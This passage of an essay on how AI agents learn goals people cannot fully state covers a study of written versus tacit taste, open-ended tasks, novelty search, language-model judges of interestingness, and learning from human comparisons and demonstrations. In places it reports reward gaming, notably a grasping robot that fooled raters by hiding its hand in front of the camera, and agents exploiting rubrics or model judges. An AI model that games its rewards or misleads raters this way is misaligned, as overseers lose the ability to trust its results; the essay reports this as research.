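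For the stories, the articulated score levels off at about 0.668, so more searching of this kind would hardly help. The gap is less certain for some other tasks. For predicting which press releases news outlets pick up, the gap is 0.025, but the missing criteria could be worth 0.130. The estimated value of the missing criteria also exceeds the gap for conference papers chosen for special presentation, a television show's favourite joke tweets, and the BBC's most-read articles, although the last rounds of searching on the BBC task added almost nothing. Thirteen of the 28 tasks had no such search.

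Conversely, the full model might score well for the wrong reasons. It might learn that stories in a certain format were posted at busy hours, which has nothing to do with taste. The researchers looked for such cues by scrambling texts to see whether the predictions held, checking whether a cue still worked within a single genre, and asking a language model whether each cue reflected quality or only circumstances. To correct for a cue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its effect from the scores. When they added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the preferred jokes and 15 percent of the others, their tests detected it.

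Subtracting 70 such cues lowered the full model's score on stories from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's score. But the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks tested this way. Spangher and colleagues argue that the procedure is too harsh because it also removes real quality that accompanies a cue. For example, a longer story may also be a better one. Their defence is fair, but this test still doesn't support the gaps in the other ten tasks.

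Timing is a serious problem even for the stories. A model given only the time and order in which stories were posted scored 0.829 at predicting upvotes, better than the full model did from the text. Allowing for timing reduced one measurement of the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. When the comparison was limited to stories posted at similar points in the order, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.089. So some, but not all, of the apparent taste for certain stories came from their being more visible.

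### Results by field

Applying the same calculation to the scores for all 28 tasks gives these shares of predictable preference that the written criteria miss:

| Field | Tasks | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| Journalism | 4 | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Humour | 5 | 4% | 15% | 32% |
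| Creative writing | 5 | 0% | 34% | 73% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 36% | 39% | 42% |

Even in fields where a computer can check correctness, those checks miss other things people care about. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that checked formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the asker would accept. Criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear predicted it better.

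The range of results within creative writing is more informative than the median. Criteria capture everything the full model finds in a guest editor's yearly selection of very short fiction, but they miss 73 percent of what it finds when the task is to predict which posts moderators will remove from four Reddit communities about books, horror stories and *Game of Thrones*. This is the largest gap in the study, and it concerns social norms more than literary taste.

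Most of the gap disappears when the articulated model has separate weights for each community. It scored 0.606 with one set of weights for all four communities and between 0.696 and 0.837 with separate weights, compared with 0.889 for the full model on the combined task. As Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, the communities cared about the same written criteria to different degrees, and the full model could identify the community from a post. A robot with one set of manners for every household would have the same problem, and asking whose house it was in would solve much of it. However, separate weights didn't close the gap in eight other tasks, so differences in weighting can't explain the results as a whole.

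Written criteria capture 85 percent of what the full model can predict about upvotes for jokes. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs do much worse, capturing a median of 30 percent across the humour tasks. Apparently, some of what makes a joke good can be described in words but not detected by a simple program.

One of the two best criteria for jokes was misdirection followed by a reveal, which a newcomer could learn to spot. The other was "virality/shareability", which a judge can apply only by already knowing what sort of joke people like to share. A language model that has read much of the internet may know this, while a person from another culture may not. Articulability therefore depends on the judge, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, and part of the humour result comes from the judge's knowledge rather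 than the written criteria. An instruction to "make the guests feel welcome" might similarly work for a robot that already knew a great deal about guests.

### Do more judges mean a larger gap?

The gaps also vary with who judges. The median gap is 0.047 when a crowd votes and 0.044 when a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each item, but only 0.022 when experts pick a few winners from a pool. Across the 28 tasks, the size of the gap correlates at 0.46 with the number of people behind each judgment. Spangher and colleagues use this correlation to link the gaps to Collins's collective tacit knowledge.

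The evidence is limited. In the voting tasks, the number of people who voted for an item largely determines whether it counts as preferred, so it isn't an independent fact about the task. In the other tasks, the number mostly reflects whether the judgments were votes, verdicts or expert picks. The properties of the judging process that the researchers examined explain only about 15 percent of the variation between tasks.

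Other explanations fit at least as well. Across 19 tasks, criteria missed an average of 30 percent when people judged a whole composition, such as a story or a paper, and 13 percent when they judged a response, such as an answer to a question. This split was noticed only after the results were in, so it needs to be tested on new data. But crowds in these data often judge stories, while the people who award prizes judge answers, and nobody has varied the number of judges while keeping the texts the same. The study therefore doesn't show that the taste of a large group is harder to describe than that of a small one.

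### What a gap costs when someone has to choose

A gap in ranking ability matters most when somebody acts on the ranking, for example when a website shows only one answer to each question. The researchers take the top-ranked answer from the articulated model and from the full model, and check whether people had chosen each one. *Selection regret* is the full model's success rate minus the articulated model's.

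| Task | Regret | 95% interval | When only one picks a winner, full model against criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 0.171 | 0.125 to 0.216 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Accepted papers | 0.109 | 0.078 to 0.140 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.067 | 0.029 to 0.103 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers chosen for special presentation | 0.065 | 0.020 to 0.109 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Upvoted stories | 0.061 | 0.013 to 0.107 | 1.5 to 1 |

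For citations, these figures imply that only the full model picked a winner in about 22 of every 100 groups, and only the articulated model did in about five. For stories, the numbers are closer to 18 and 12, so the articulated criteria are often right where the full model is wrong. Regret was positive in 13 of the 16 tasks tested.

Regret can be higher even when the gap is smaller. The gap for accepted mathematics answers is 0.012, a quarter of the gap for votes on such answers, but the regret is 0.067, compared with 0.014 for votes. When the best candidates are close, a slight error in the ranking can change the winner.

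### What is in the gap?

Spangher and colleagues argue by elimination that the gap is tacit knowledge, but they don't claim to have shown it. They tried more criteria, better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores, and a gap remained. Methods they didn't try might still narrow it. For example, no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a rubric by an experienced fiction editor might close some of the gap that automatic searches left. The full model's score also comes from a single training run per task.

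One experiment shows that much of what the criteria miss can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing its upvote count. A second model, trained only on the descriptions of all 76,867 training stories, scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore kept 77 percent of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria. They mostly reported the events and tone of the stories, and in a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from them made almost no difference.

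Words could describe most of the relevant features of a story, so the gap does not consist of qualities in the prose that no description could convey. The model had to learn from thousands of examples how those features add up to a story that readers like, because nobody had written that down. This is close to Sibley's view that plain descriptions contain the evidence for a judgment of taste, but nobody can state the conditions under which that evidence is sufficient.

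The mathematics answers suggest why such conditions are hard to state. The written criteria reward a complete derivation, but voters sometimes prefer a hint that leaves the rest to the asker. Hints made up 60 percent of the upvoted answers that the criteria underrated, and 20 percent of comparable upvoted answers that they rated well. A rule favouring hints wouldn't help, because hints were slightly less popular than other answers overall. When the researchers turned dozens of such observations into new criteria, the gap shrank by at most 0.025 on any task, and on most tasks it didn't shrink at all.

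The judge may also have relevant information that the criteria don't capture. When the researchers asked it which papers would be highly cited, without giving it criteria, its answers scored 0.835. Adding these answers to the criteria raised the articulated model's score to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. A yes or no doesn't explain anything, so this isn't articulation, and the judge may have memorized some famous papers. But the result is similar to the one for the medical rubrics, where one overall mark worked as well as an elaborate scoring scheme. On the stories, the direct question did worse than the criteria, so asking for an overall verdict doesn't always help.

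### Does unwritten taste go out of date?

If Collins and Kusch are right that groups keep changing what counts, a model that has learned a group's taste should become less accurate over time. Spangher and colleagues tested this by training a model on data from earlier years and using it to predict later ones.

| Task | Trained up to | Score on later items | Score when trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
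| Joke upvotes | 2018 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Press releases picked up | 2021 | 0.668 | 0.734 |
| Accepted papers | 2024 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Papers chosen for special presentation | 2024 | 0.587 | 0.595 |
| BBC most-read articles | 2022 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

The model's advantage over the written criteria on jokes fell from 0.060 to 0.007 when it was tested on jokes from two years later, so almost everything it had learned beyond the criteria was no longer useful. On press releases, it fell behind the criteria. On the other three tasks, it lost very little.

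The comparison somewhat favours the criteria, because the search for them used texts from all years and the older models had fewer examples to learn from. Even so, the results suggest that Collins and Kusch describe some kinds of taste much better than others. A robot that tells jokes at dinner would need fresh examples every year or so, while one that picks BBC texts for the hosts to read might not need them as often.

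### Selecting by the written part

Training a model on written criteria pushes it toward whatever scores well. To see where this might lead, Spangher and colleagues had three language models write stories under six instructions, and added stories people wrote for the same prompts. They then ranked the whole pool twice, once with the articulated model and once with the full model.

On average, the full model's top-ranked story was at about the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's top-ranked story was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the articulated model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which had perfect marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account with no dialogue, which had zero for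 escalation and payoff and perfect marks for voice.

The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They explain the asymmetry by noting that the full model can use the written criteria, so the option it rates highest tends to meet them, while the articulated model uses only those criteria.

That explanation is incomplete. Suppose the full model's score is the written score plus an unwritten part, and both parts follow a bell curve. The articulated model leaves out the unwritten part, but the correlation between the two scores is the same in both directions, so each model's top-ranked story should rank equally high under the other. Something else must cause the asymmetry. One possibility is that the criteria sort stories coarsely. Suppose two of four stories meet all the criteria and tie for first place. The full model scores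 those two 10 and 4, and the others 6 and 5. Its top-ranked story is therefore also tied for first under the articulated model. But the articulated model can only choose at random between the tied stories, so half the time it picks the one that the full model ranks last.

If that is the cause, finer criteria would help even if they covered nothing new. The experiment can't show whether it is, and no person judged which of the favourites was better, so both models could be poor judges of machine-written stories. Spangher and colleagues also left reinforcement learning on the criteria to future work. In the rubric experiments described earlier, training on written criteria improved a small model's writing, according to judges who had no rubric. A partial standard can evidently improve a weak writer, but what it leaves out may matter more once the writer meets every listed criterion.

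## What if the task has no end, or its goal is not settled at the start?

People can vote on a short story because it is finished, but the hosts' menu will never be finished, and the standard for judging it will develop along the way. Many open-ended tasks have only one of these features, and the two cause different problems. Some other goals have a definite end state, but an agent that aims at it will miss it.

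### Activities that are never finished

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts motions, which aim at an end they haven't yet reached, with activities that already contain their end. For example, someone losing weight is not yet thin, but someone seeing something has already seen it.

In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) draws a similar distinction, which he thinks may be the one Aristotle had in mind. An activity is *telic* if it has a built-in point at which it is finished, like walking home, and *atelic* if it doesn't, like going for a walk or spending time with friends. A walker can stop, but no outcome completes the walk. Setiya is concerned about people who care mostly about telic activities, because each time they finish a project that gives their lives meaning, they remove it from their lives.

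An atelic activity has no end state to show a robot, but the robot can still be rewarded for some atelic activities, such as maintenance goals. "Keep the kitchen clean" has no end, but it is easy to state, and the robot can earn a reward of 1 for every step at which the kitchen is clean. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) if the kitchen stays clean forever, and 1 if it is clean only at the first step.

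Photographs of a clean kitchen would also work as examples of a state to maintain. Eysenbach and colleagues' method suits this kind of goal because it counts success at later steps too. Backward exploration can also start from the clean kitchen. But if the designer ends each attempt as soon as the kitchen is clean, the robot will learn to clean it without learning to keep it clean.

Keeping the guests company is harder. The robot could earn a reward for every good minute of conversation, but someone would have to decide what a good minute is, which is a question of taste and social norms. That question would be just as hard if the evening had a fixed closing time, so the difficulty doesn't come from the task having no end.

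### Learning what to want

Sometimes a person pursues a goal to find out what is good about it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration*. A review of her book *Aspiration* (2018) describes her example of Gina, a student considering a music appreciation class. Gina doesn't care much for classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is unhappy that she doesn't care more. She can't say what she hopes to gain, because if she knew, she would already value it.

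Callard argues that Gina can still act rationally. In an interview quoted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen talks to philosopher Agnes Callard* (2018), she discusses what she calls *proleptic* reasons, which a person can rationally act on while knowing they aren't exactly the right ones. In a review of *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that the change Callard describes happens gradually, with fits and starts, and not through any single decision.

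Suppose a robot chooses Gina's music and learns what she likes from her choices. In September, she picks pop over classical music 80 percent of the time. In June, after the class, she picks pop 30 percent of the time. Under the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues, with β at 1, pop's reward is 1.39 higher than classical music's in September and 0.85 lower in June. If the data contain equal numbers of choices from the two months, pop wins 55 percent of the time overall. A learner that fits one fixed reward to these data estimates that pop's reward is 0.20 higher, which is wrong for both months.

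Giving recent choices more weight would correct the estimate in June, but it wouldn't help in September, when Gina's choices between songs don't reveal what she will like in June. A robot that maximised her September reward would play her mostly pop and could prevent the change she was hoping for. Her decision to take the class is better evidence, but the robot could easily misread it as a sign that she already likes classical music or wants an easy grade.

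*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* disputes that aspiration needs its own kind of reason, and argues that Callard's aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If Gina is simply curious, the robot can infer her curiosity and play her some Schubert. Her curiosity can guide what the robot tries next, but it doesn't supply the standard Gina will later use to judge whether the class was worth taking.

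The goal of art or research may not be settled at the start, because people sometimes understand only afterwards why a work succeeded. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal, and that great discoveries often don't come from pursuing an objective. The Apollo programme is an exception, since it had a fixed goal and reached it. Where the claim holds, nobody can identify the rewarding state at the start, so an agent can't search backward from it. Any reward the agent infers from people's judgments will reflect the standards they held when they made those judgments.

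### States that trying prevents

A host who orders her guests to be spontaneous makes it harder for them to be so. Elster's *States that are Essentially by-products* describes mental and social states that arise only as by-products of actions taken for other reasons, because trying to produce them prevents them. He gives spontaneity as an example in a book chapter of the same title, and calls the attempt to produce such states "excess of will".

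The goal here may be settled, and people may think they recognise it when they see it. Suppose the hosts watch videos of their dinners and reward the robot whenever they think it has acted spontaneously. Training will favour whatever looks spontaneous, such as bursting into song over dessert. But whether an act is spontaneous depends on how it came about, which a video may not show. The rule against deceiving the hosts was hard to check for the same reason.

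Elster's point is about deliberate attempts, so it applies to the robot only if training has made it aim at seeming spontaneous. It also doesn't rule out one person arranging conditions that help another be spontaneous. A host can't become spontaneous by deciding to be, but she can put out a game after dinner and leave her guests to play it. The hosts could reward the robot for doing the same. It would be better not to add a bonus for laughter, because that would give the robot a reason to keep interfering.

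### Searching without an objective

Some goals are hard to reach by heading straight for them, even though trying to reach them doesn't make them impossible. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied this with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot succeeds if it finishes within five units of a marked spot. The maze is *deceptive* because some dead ends lead close to the goal, and a robot in one of them has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. This is a problem for the obvious training method, which gives the robot a higher score for finishing closer to the spot.

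Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tests a population of candidates, keeps those with the best scores and makes altered copies of them. Here the candidates are small neural networks, each of which is a policy for the robot. The program runs each network in the maze, records where the robot finishes and computes a novelty score:

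$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the robot's final position, and the *μ*s are the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The score is the average of the squared distances from *x* to the *μ*s. If *k* is 3 and the nearest robots finished 1, 1 and 2 units away, the score is (1 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2. If they finished 10, 10 and 20 units away, it is 200.

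Robots with a high enough score enter the archive, and the highest-scoring networks reproduce. Once several robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there gets a very low score, so the search spreads out. Whether a robot has reached the goal affects only when the program stops.

These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty search | Reward for closeness | Random selection |
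|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, compared with 56,334 for the reward based on closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, that reward did no better than choosing parents at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result on its most deceptive maze. Novelty search solved it in 48 of 100 runs, a related method that rewards unexpected behaviour solved it in 67, and a search guided by the objective never solved it.

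This is good evidence that a reward for getting closer can be useless, but straight-line distance is a poor reward for a maze. Rewarding distance along the corridors would not lead the agent into dead ends, and a designer with a map could compute that distance by working backward from the goal. The mazes also have a fixed goal that a program can recognise. The experiments therefore show that ignoring an objective can help an agent reach it, but not that novelty leads anywhere worthwhile when there is no objective.

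The last row of the table supports the common objection that novelty alone isn't enough when the space of possible behaviours is large. With two outer walls gone, a robot can wander into the empty space outside, where each slightly different direction counts as new, so it can keep being rewarded for novelty without learning anything about the maze.

Novelty search probably struggles outside the walls because being different there is so easy. The size of the space of behaviours doesn't seem to be the problem by itself. In the enclosed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley also tried recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers to compare instead of two, and novelty search did about as well as before. They suggest that this is because the networks start small and grow, so simple behaviours appear before chaotic ones.

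Novelty search also depends on what its designers choose to compare. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Comparing final positions worked because they already knew that location is what matters in a maze. A cook that searched for new menus would need a measure based on what matters in a menu, or it could keep scoring as novel by adding one more pea to the soup each time. Someone has to decide which differences between menus count, and that decision includes much of the standard that the hosts couldn't state.

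### Letting a model decide what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to decide which tasks are interesting enough for an agent to learn next. The paper argues that agents tend to exploit any simple formula for novelty, while models trained on human writing have already learned what people find interesting.

Their system chooses which tasks an agent should practise. It first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. This favours tasks that are neither already mastered nor far too hard. A language model is then given a list of tasks the agent does well and labels other tasks interesting or boring. The system multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001. If the agent is progressing equally fast on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, the labels raise the share of practice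 spent on interesting tasks from 14 percent to over 99 percent.

The main test used those numbers of tasks in a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The boring tasks were repeats of interesting ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for the agent.

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
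|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the model's labels | 14 | 82 | 78% |

A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 percent of the time, and each figure is the median of ten runs. The gains are large, and the agent that focused on interesting tasks even learned more of the boring ones.

But Zhang and colleagues chose the 15 interesting tasks in advance, after removing the parts of the game that concern survival. They also designed the boring tasks to be boring. The instruction "skip the repeats" would have conveyed most of the distinction. Two further tests, which used combinations and synonyms of the interesting tasks, also relied on distinctions that are easy to state. The experiments show that the model's labels improve training, but they don't test whether the model can spot promising work when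 people can't say what makes it promising.

A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a model to invent new tasks and write the code for their environments. A model then judges whether each new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in an archive. This is close to novelty search, except that it uses a model's judgment instead of a distance measure.

### Does the model know what is interesting?

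*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that exploring agents define interest by their own history or take it from a model, without comparing it with what people select. The paper makes this comparison for mathematics and finds that combining a language model's judgments with features that a program can compute matches mathematicians' selections better than using either alone.

The problems an agent explores could also depend on which model it consults. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared models' ratings of mathematics problems with those of 63 people recruited online. Mistral's models came closer to people's views of which problems were interesting, while other model families came closer on which were difficult.

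High agreement between people and models can also mean very little. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) found that people and models generally agree on whether an image is interesting, but almost all the images in the study counted as interesting. Two judges who each said yes to a random 95 percent of images would agree on about 90 percent of them.

A learned model of what people find interesting mostly moves the standard into the model without stating it. This can still be useful, because the model can answer thousands of questions a day, which a person can't, and researchers can check its answers against people's choices. But nobody can read the standard or correct a line of it. The model also learns the standard from existing text, which is a drawback when the standard is still developing. Spangher and colleagues found that a model's predictions about which jokes people like went out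 of date within two years.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises a different objection, that what helps a person learn may not help a machine. A robot might know a thousand recipes but be unable to hold a wet spoon. Most people would find practising with spoons boring, and if the model also classified it as boring, the system of Zhang and colleagues would cut that practice by a factor of a thousand, however fast the robot was improving. The list of what the agent can already do might prevent this mistake, but only if the model can identify what such a robot needs. The objection matters less for the hosts' menu, which is meant to interest people.

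Zhang and colleagues' criticism of novelty formulas could also apply to their own judge, a model whose verdicts an agent might learn to exploit. Their design limits this risk because the model just selects the tasks, and the agent is rewarded only for completing them. If the model's verdict became the reward, the agent would have the same incentives as the language models that learned to satisfy rubrics.

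### Cutting the task into episodes

Perhaps an agent never needs to face an open-ended task, because someone can always divide it into short ones. Zhang and colleagues did this in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4 proposed tasks, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote code to check whether the agent had done each one. Every task ends, so the agent always has an ordinary reward even though the supply of tasks is endless. The agent learned more tasks than agents that practised random ones, but those agents were easy to beat because most of the random tasks were too hard.

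Setiya gives a more general reason to think that an endless task can be cut into parts. People can only spend time with friends by doing something in particular together, and they can only do philosophy by doing something like reading a book or working on a problem. Similarly, the hosts could ask for a spring menu, score it, and then ask for a summer one. Cutting up a maintenance goal loses almost nothing, since the hosts only wanted the kitchen to be clean every day.

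Treating each season as a separate episode harms the menu more. Suppose the cook can either repeat its best dishes and score 8 every season, or experiment now, score 5, and score 9 in every season after that. Over ten seasons, repeating earns 80 points and experimenting earns 86. A robot that maximises each season's score separately will always repeat. The hosts could make it count later seasons too, but then the episodes are no longer separate and the task again has no end.

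Cutting an endless task into pieces can also change what the agent is trying to do. If the robot keeps the hosts company by playing cards and earns a point for each finished game, ten-minute games earn six points an hour and half-hour games earn two. The robot will hurry, although the hosts wanted company and didn't care how many games they finished. In Setiya's terms, the hosts play cards in order to spend time together, but this reward makes spending time with them a means for the robot to finish games.

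An open-ended learner also needs a way to choose its next episode. In the simulated kitchen, code can check that the agent has sliced the potato, but GPT-4 must judge whether slicing potatoes was worth learning and whether the whole series of tasks is leading to anything useful.

Finally, a standard that develops can change the value of finished work. The hosts might give a strange spring soup 4 out of 10 and realise two years later that it led to the best dishes the cook makes. If scores are final when the season ends, the robot never learns that the soup was a good idea. Letting the hosts raise the score later would allow the robot to learn this, but then the spring episode would never really end.

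## What can an agent learn from when explanation and end states both fall short?

A host who can't describe a good menu can still taste two soups and say which she prefers, and a baker can compare two lumps of dough in the same way. Even if both options are wrong, a robot can learn from the choice which one came closer. An agent can also learn from watching people work, from their approval of its individual steps, and from decisions they make for their own reasons, such as whether to come back for another dinner. People can give these signals without stating the goal, but they still have to see, do or foresee something.

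### Choosing between two clips

Researchers had trained agents on people's comparisons for years, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the approach work for neural networks. Their agent practises using a predicted reward. Meanwhile, a person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A reward model learns to predict these choices. If *R* is the sum of the predicted rewards for every step in a clip, the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

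$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

This is the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β set to 1.

Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 1 and clip B a total of 0. It predicts a 73 percent chance that the baker will prefer A, but she picks B. Training reduces a loss equal to −log of the probability the model gave to her choice, here −log 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of this loss is 0.73 for A's total and −0.73 for B's, so a step of size one half lowers A's total to 0.63 and raises B's to 0.37. The model now gives A a 57 percent chance. If she had picked A, each total would have moved by only 0.13.

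Training adjusts a network's weights, which also changes the totals of similar clips. The reward model can therefore score a lump the baker has never touched, provided the robot's sensors detect what she feels. The model also allows for people answering at random 10 percent of the time, so its prediction never exceeds 95 percent, which limits how much one mistaken answer can change the model.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game.

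The best-known demonstration is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person understands "do a backflip", but the instruction is hard to turn into code, and a robot that has landed a backflip looks much like one that has stood still. The robot learned the move in about 70 hours of simulated practice, using about 900 human comparisons of video clips that took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward function, which multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on its height and two other measurements. The robot trained with this function also flipped, but OpenAI found the result much less elegant. Nothing in the formula represents elegance, although the people comparing clips could take it into account. The evidence is informal, since the researchers gave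 the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos.

### What the raters can't see

In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. Raters need to be able to see the facts that matter, and in this case the fix depended on somebody noticing the trick.

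The reward model also can't represent a goal such as different flowers in two rooms, because it adds up Markov rewards. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four observations, and for harder cases they suggest a network that reads the whole sequence. But a memory won't help with the cutting board if every clip lasts two seconds, because no rater will see the chicken and the salad in the same clip. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame, and watching whole dinners would take far more of people's time.

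People also have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the volleys went on and on.

Disagreement between raters causes a less visible problem. If two of three hosts always prefer clip A and the third always prefers clip B, the best fit puts A's total reward 0.69 above B's. A single host who hesitates and picks A two times out of three would produce the same difference. The reward therefore doesn't show whether the hosts are unsure or one of them strongly objects.

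### A waterfall with no reward function

Most tests of such methods use tasks that already have a reward function, so that researchers can check the result. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a competition without one. It takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build with blocks. Teams had to build agents for four tasks:

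- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build an animal pen beside a village house and lead a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village

The organisers supplied written descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks. Human judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better. The proposal calls human evaluation an "unavoidable evil", because any automatic score would probably require the formal definition that these tasks lack.

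The *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three best teams finished close together using very different methods. The winner, KAIROS, combined hand-written routines with a navigation policy that imitated people and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The runner-up used only imitation, with a memory that helped its agent stay near the waterfall it had just made. None of the top teams collected human feedback during training. Even the best agents completed the easiest task, finding a cave, far less often than people did, and no team made much progress on the house-building task.

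In 2022, teams could start from a model that had already learned to move around Minecraft. These are some of the scores in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), which come from the judges' comparisons and have meaning only relative to each other:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
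| Expert player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won by writing scripts for the parts of each task its members could describe and training image detectors for the rest. UniTeam searched the recordings for a similar situation and copied what the person did next. *BEDD*, a dataset paper by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), reports that judges found GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human rate but did poorly at choosing a location and taking a good picture. The team had written code for making a waterfall, but not for the beauty the task also required.

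In 2022, KAIROS switched to combining imitation with comparisons of the kind Christiano and colleagues used. It scored slightly below the imitation baseline, as did another team that tried to learn a reward from comparisons. This is weak evidence against comparisons, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. The judges' 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, partly because the judges also answered other questions and explained their choices. At that rate, ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons, far fewer than the 900 used to teach a single backflip. Shorter clips would have allowed more, but a short clip may not show whether a house matches its village.

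The newest results come from Mirror, a system described in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One model learns from videos of people playing and generates a video of what should happen next. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video, tries them, and learns from what actually happens. Mirror needs no reward and no record of which keys people pressed, although such records improve it slightly.

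| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, from video only | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded key presses | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Best other learned agent | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp's scripts | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror is a clear advance on the cave and waterfall tasks, but no learned agent in the comparison ever built a pen or a house. The comparison doesn't include the latest general-purpose language models, so it may understate what current systems can do. Mirror and GoUp both succeeded 36 percent of the time on the waterfall, but Ryu and colleagues counted successes by objective criteria and didn't ask judges which waterfall was prettier. We can therefore infer little from that result about which agent's waterfall people would prefer.

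### Watching people work

A demonstration shows the whole trajectory, including things the finished result hides. If the host washes the board between the chicken and the lettuce, the robot sees her do it. It also sees her work by the window and use a blue bowl. If she does all this in ten demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether she cares about the clean board, the daylight or the bowl. It would learn more from one demonstration in which shopping covers the counter by the window and she has to work elsewhere than from ten that are alike. So a demonstrator has to vary what doesn't matter, which she may not think to do.

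Copying everything would let a robot avoid the question, but only while its situation resembles the recordings. Ryu and colleagues report that agents trained on recorded actions drifted into unfamiliar situations on long tasks such as making a waterfall. Forgetting adds to the problem. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes some of the 2022 baseline's failures on the waterfall, pen and house tasks to how little of the recent past it could see.

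The demonstrator must also be able to do the task in a way the robot can observe and copy. People can't easily show a one-legged robot how to move, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons. A baker can show a robot how she kneads, but a video doesn't record how hard she presses. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that some actions can't be inferred from video alone because they leave no visible trace.

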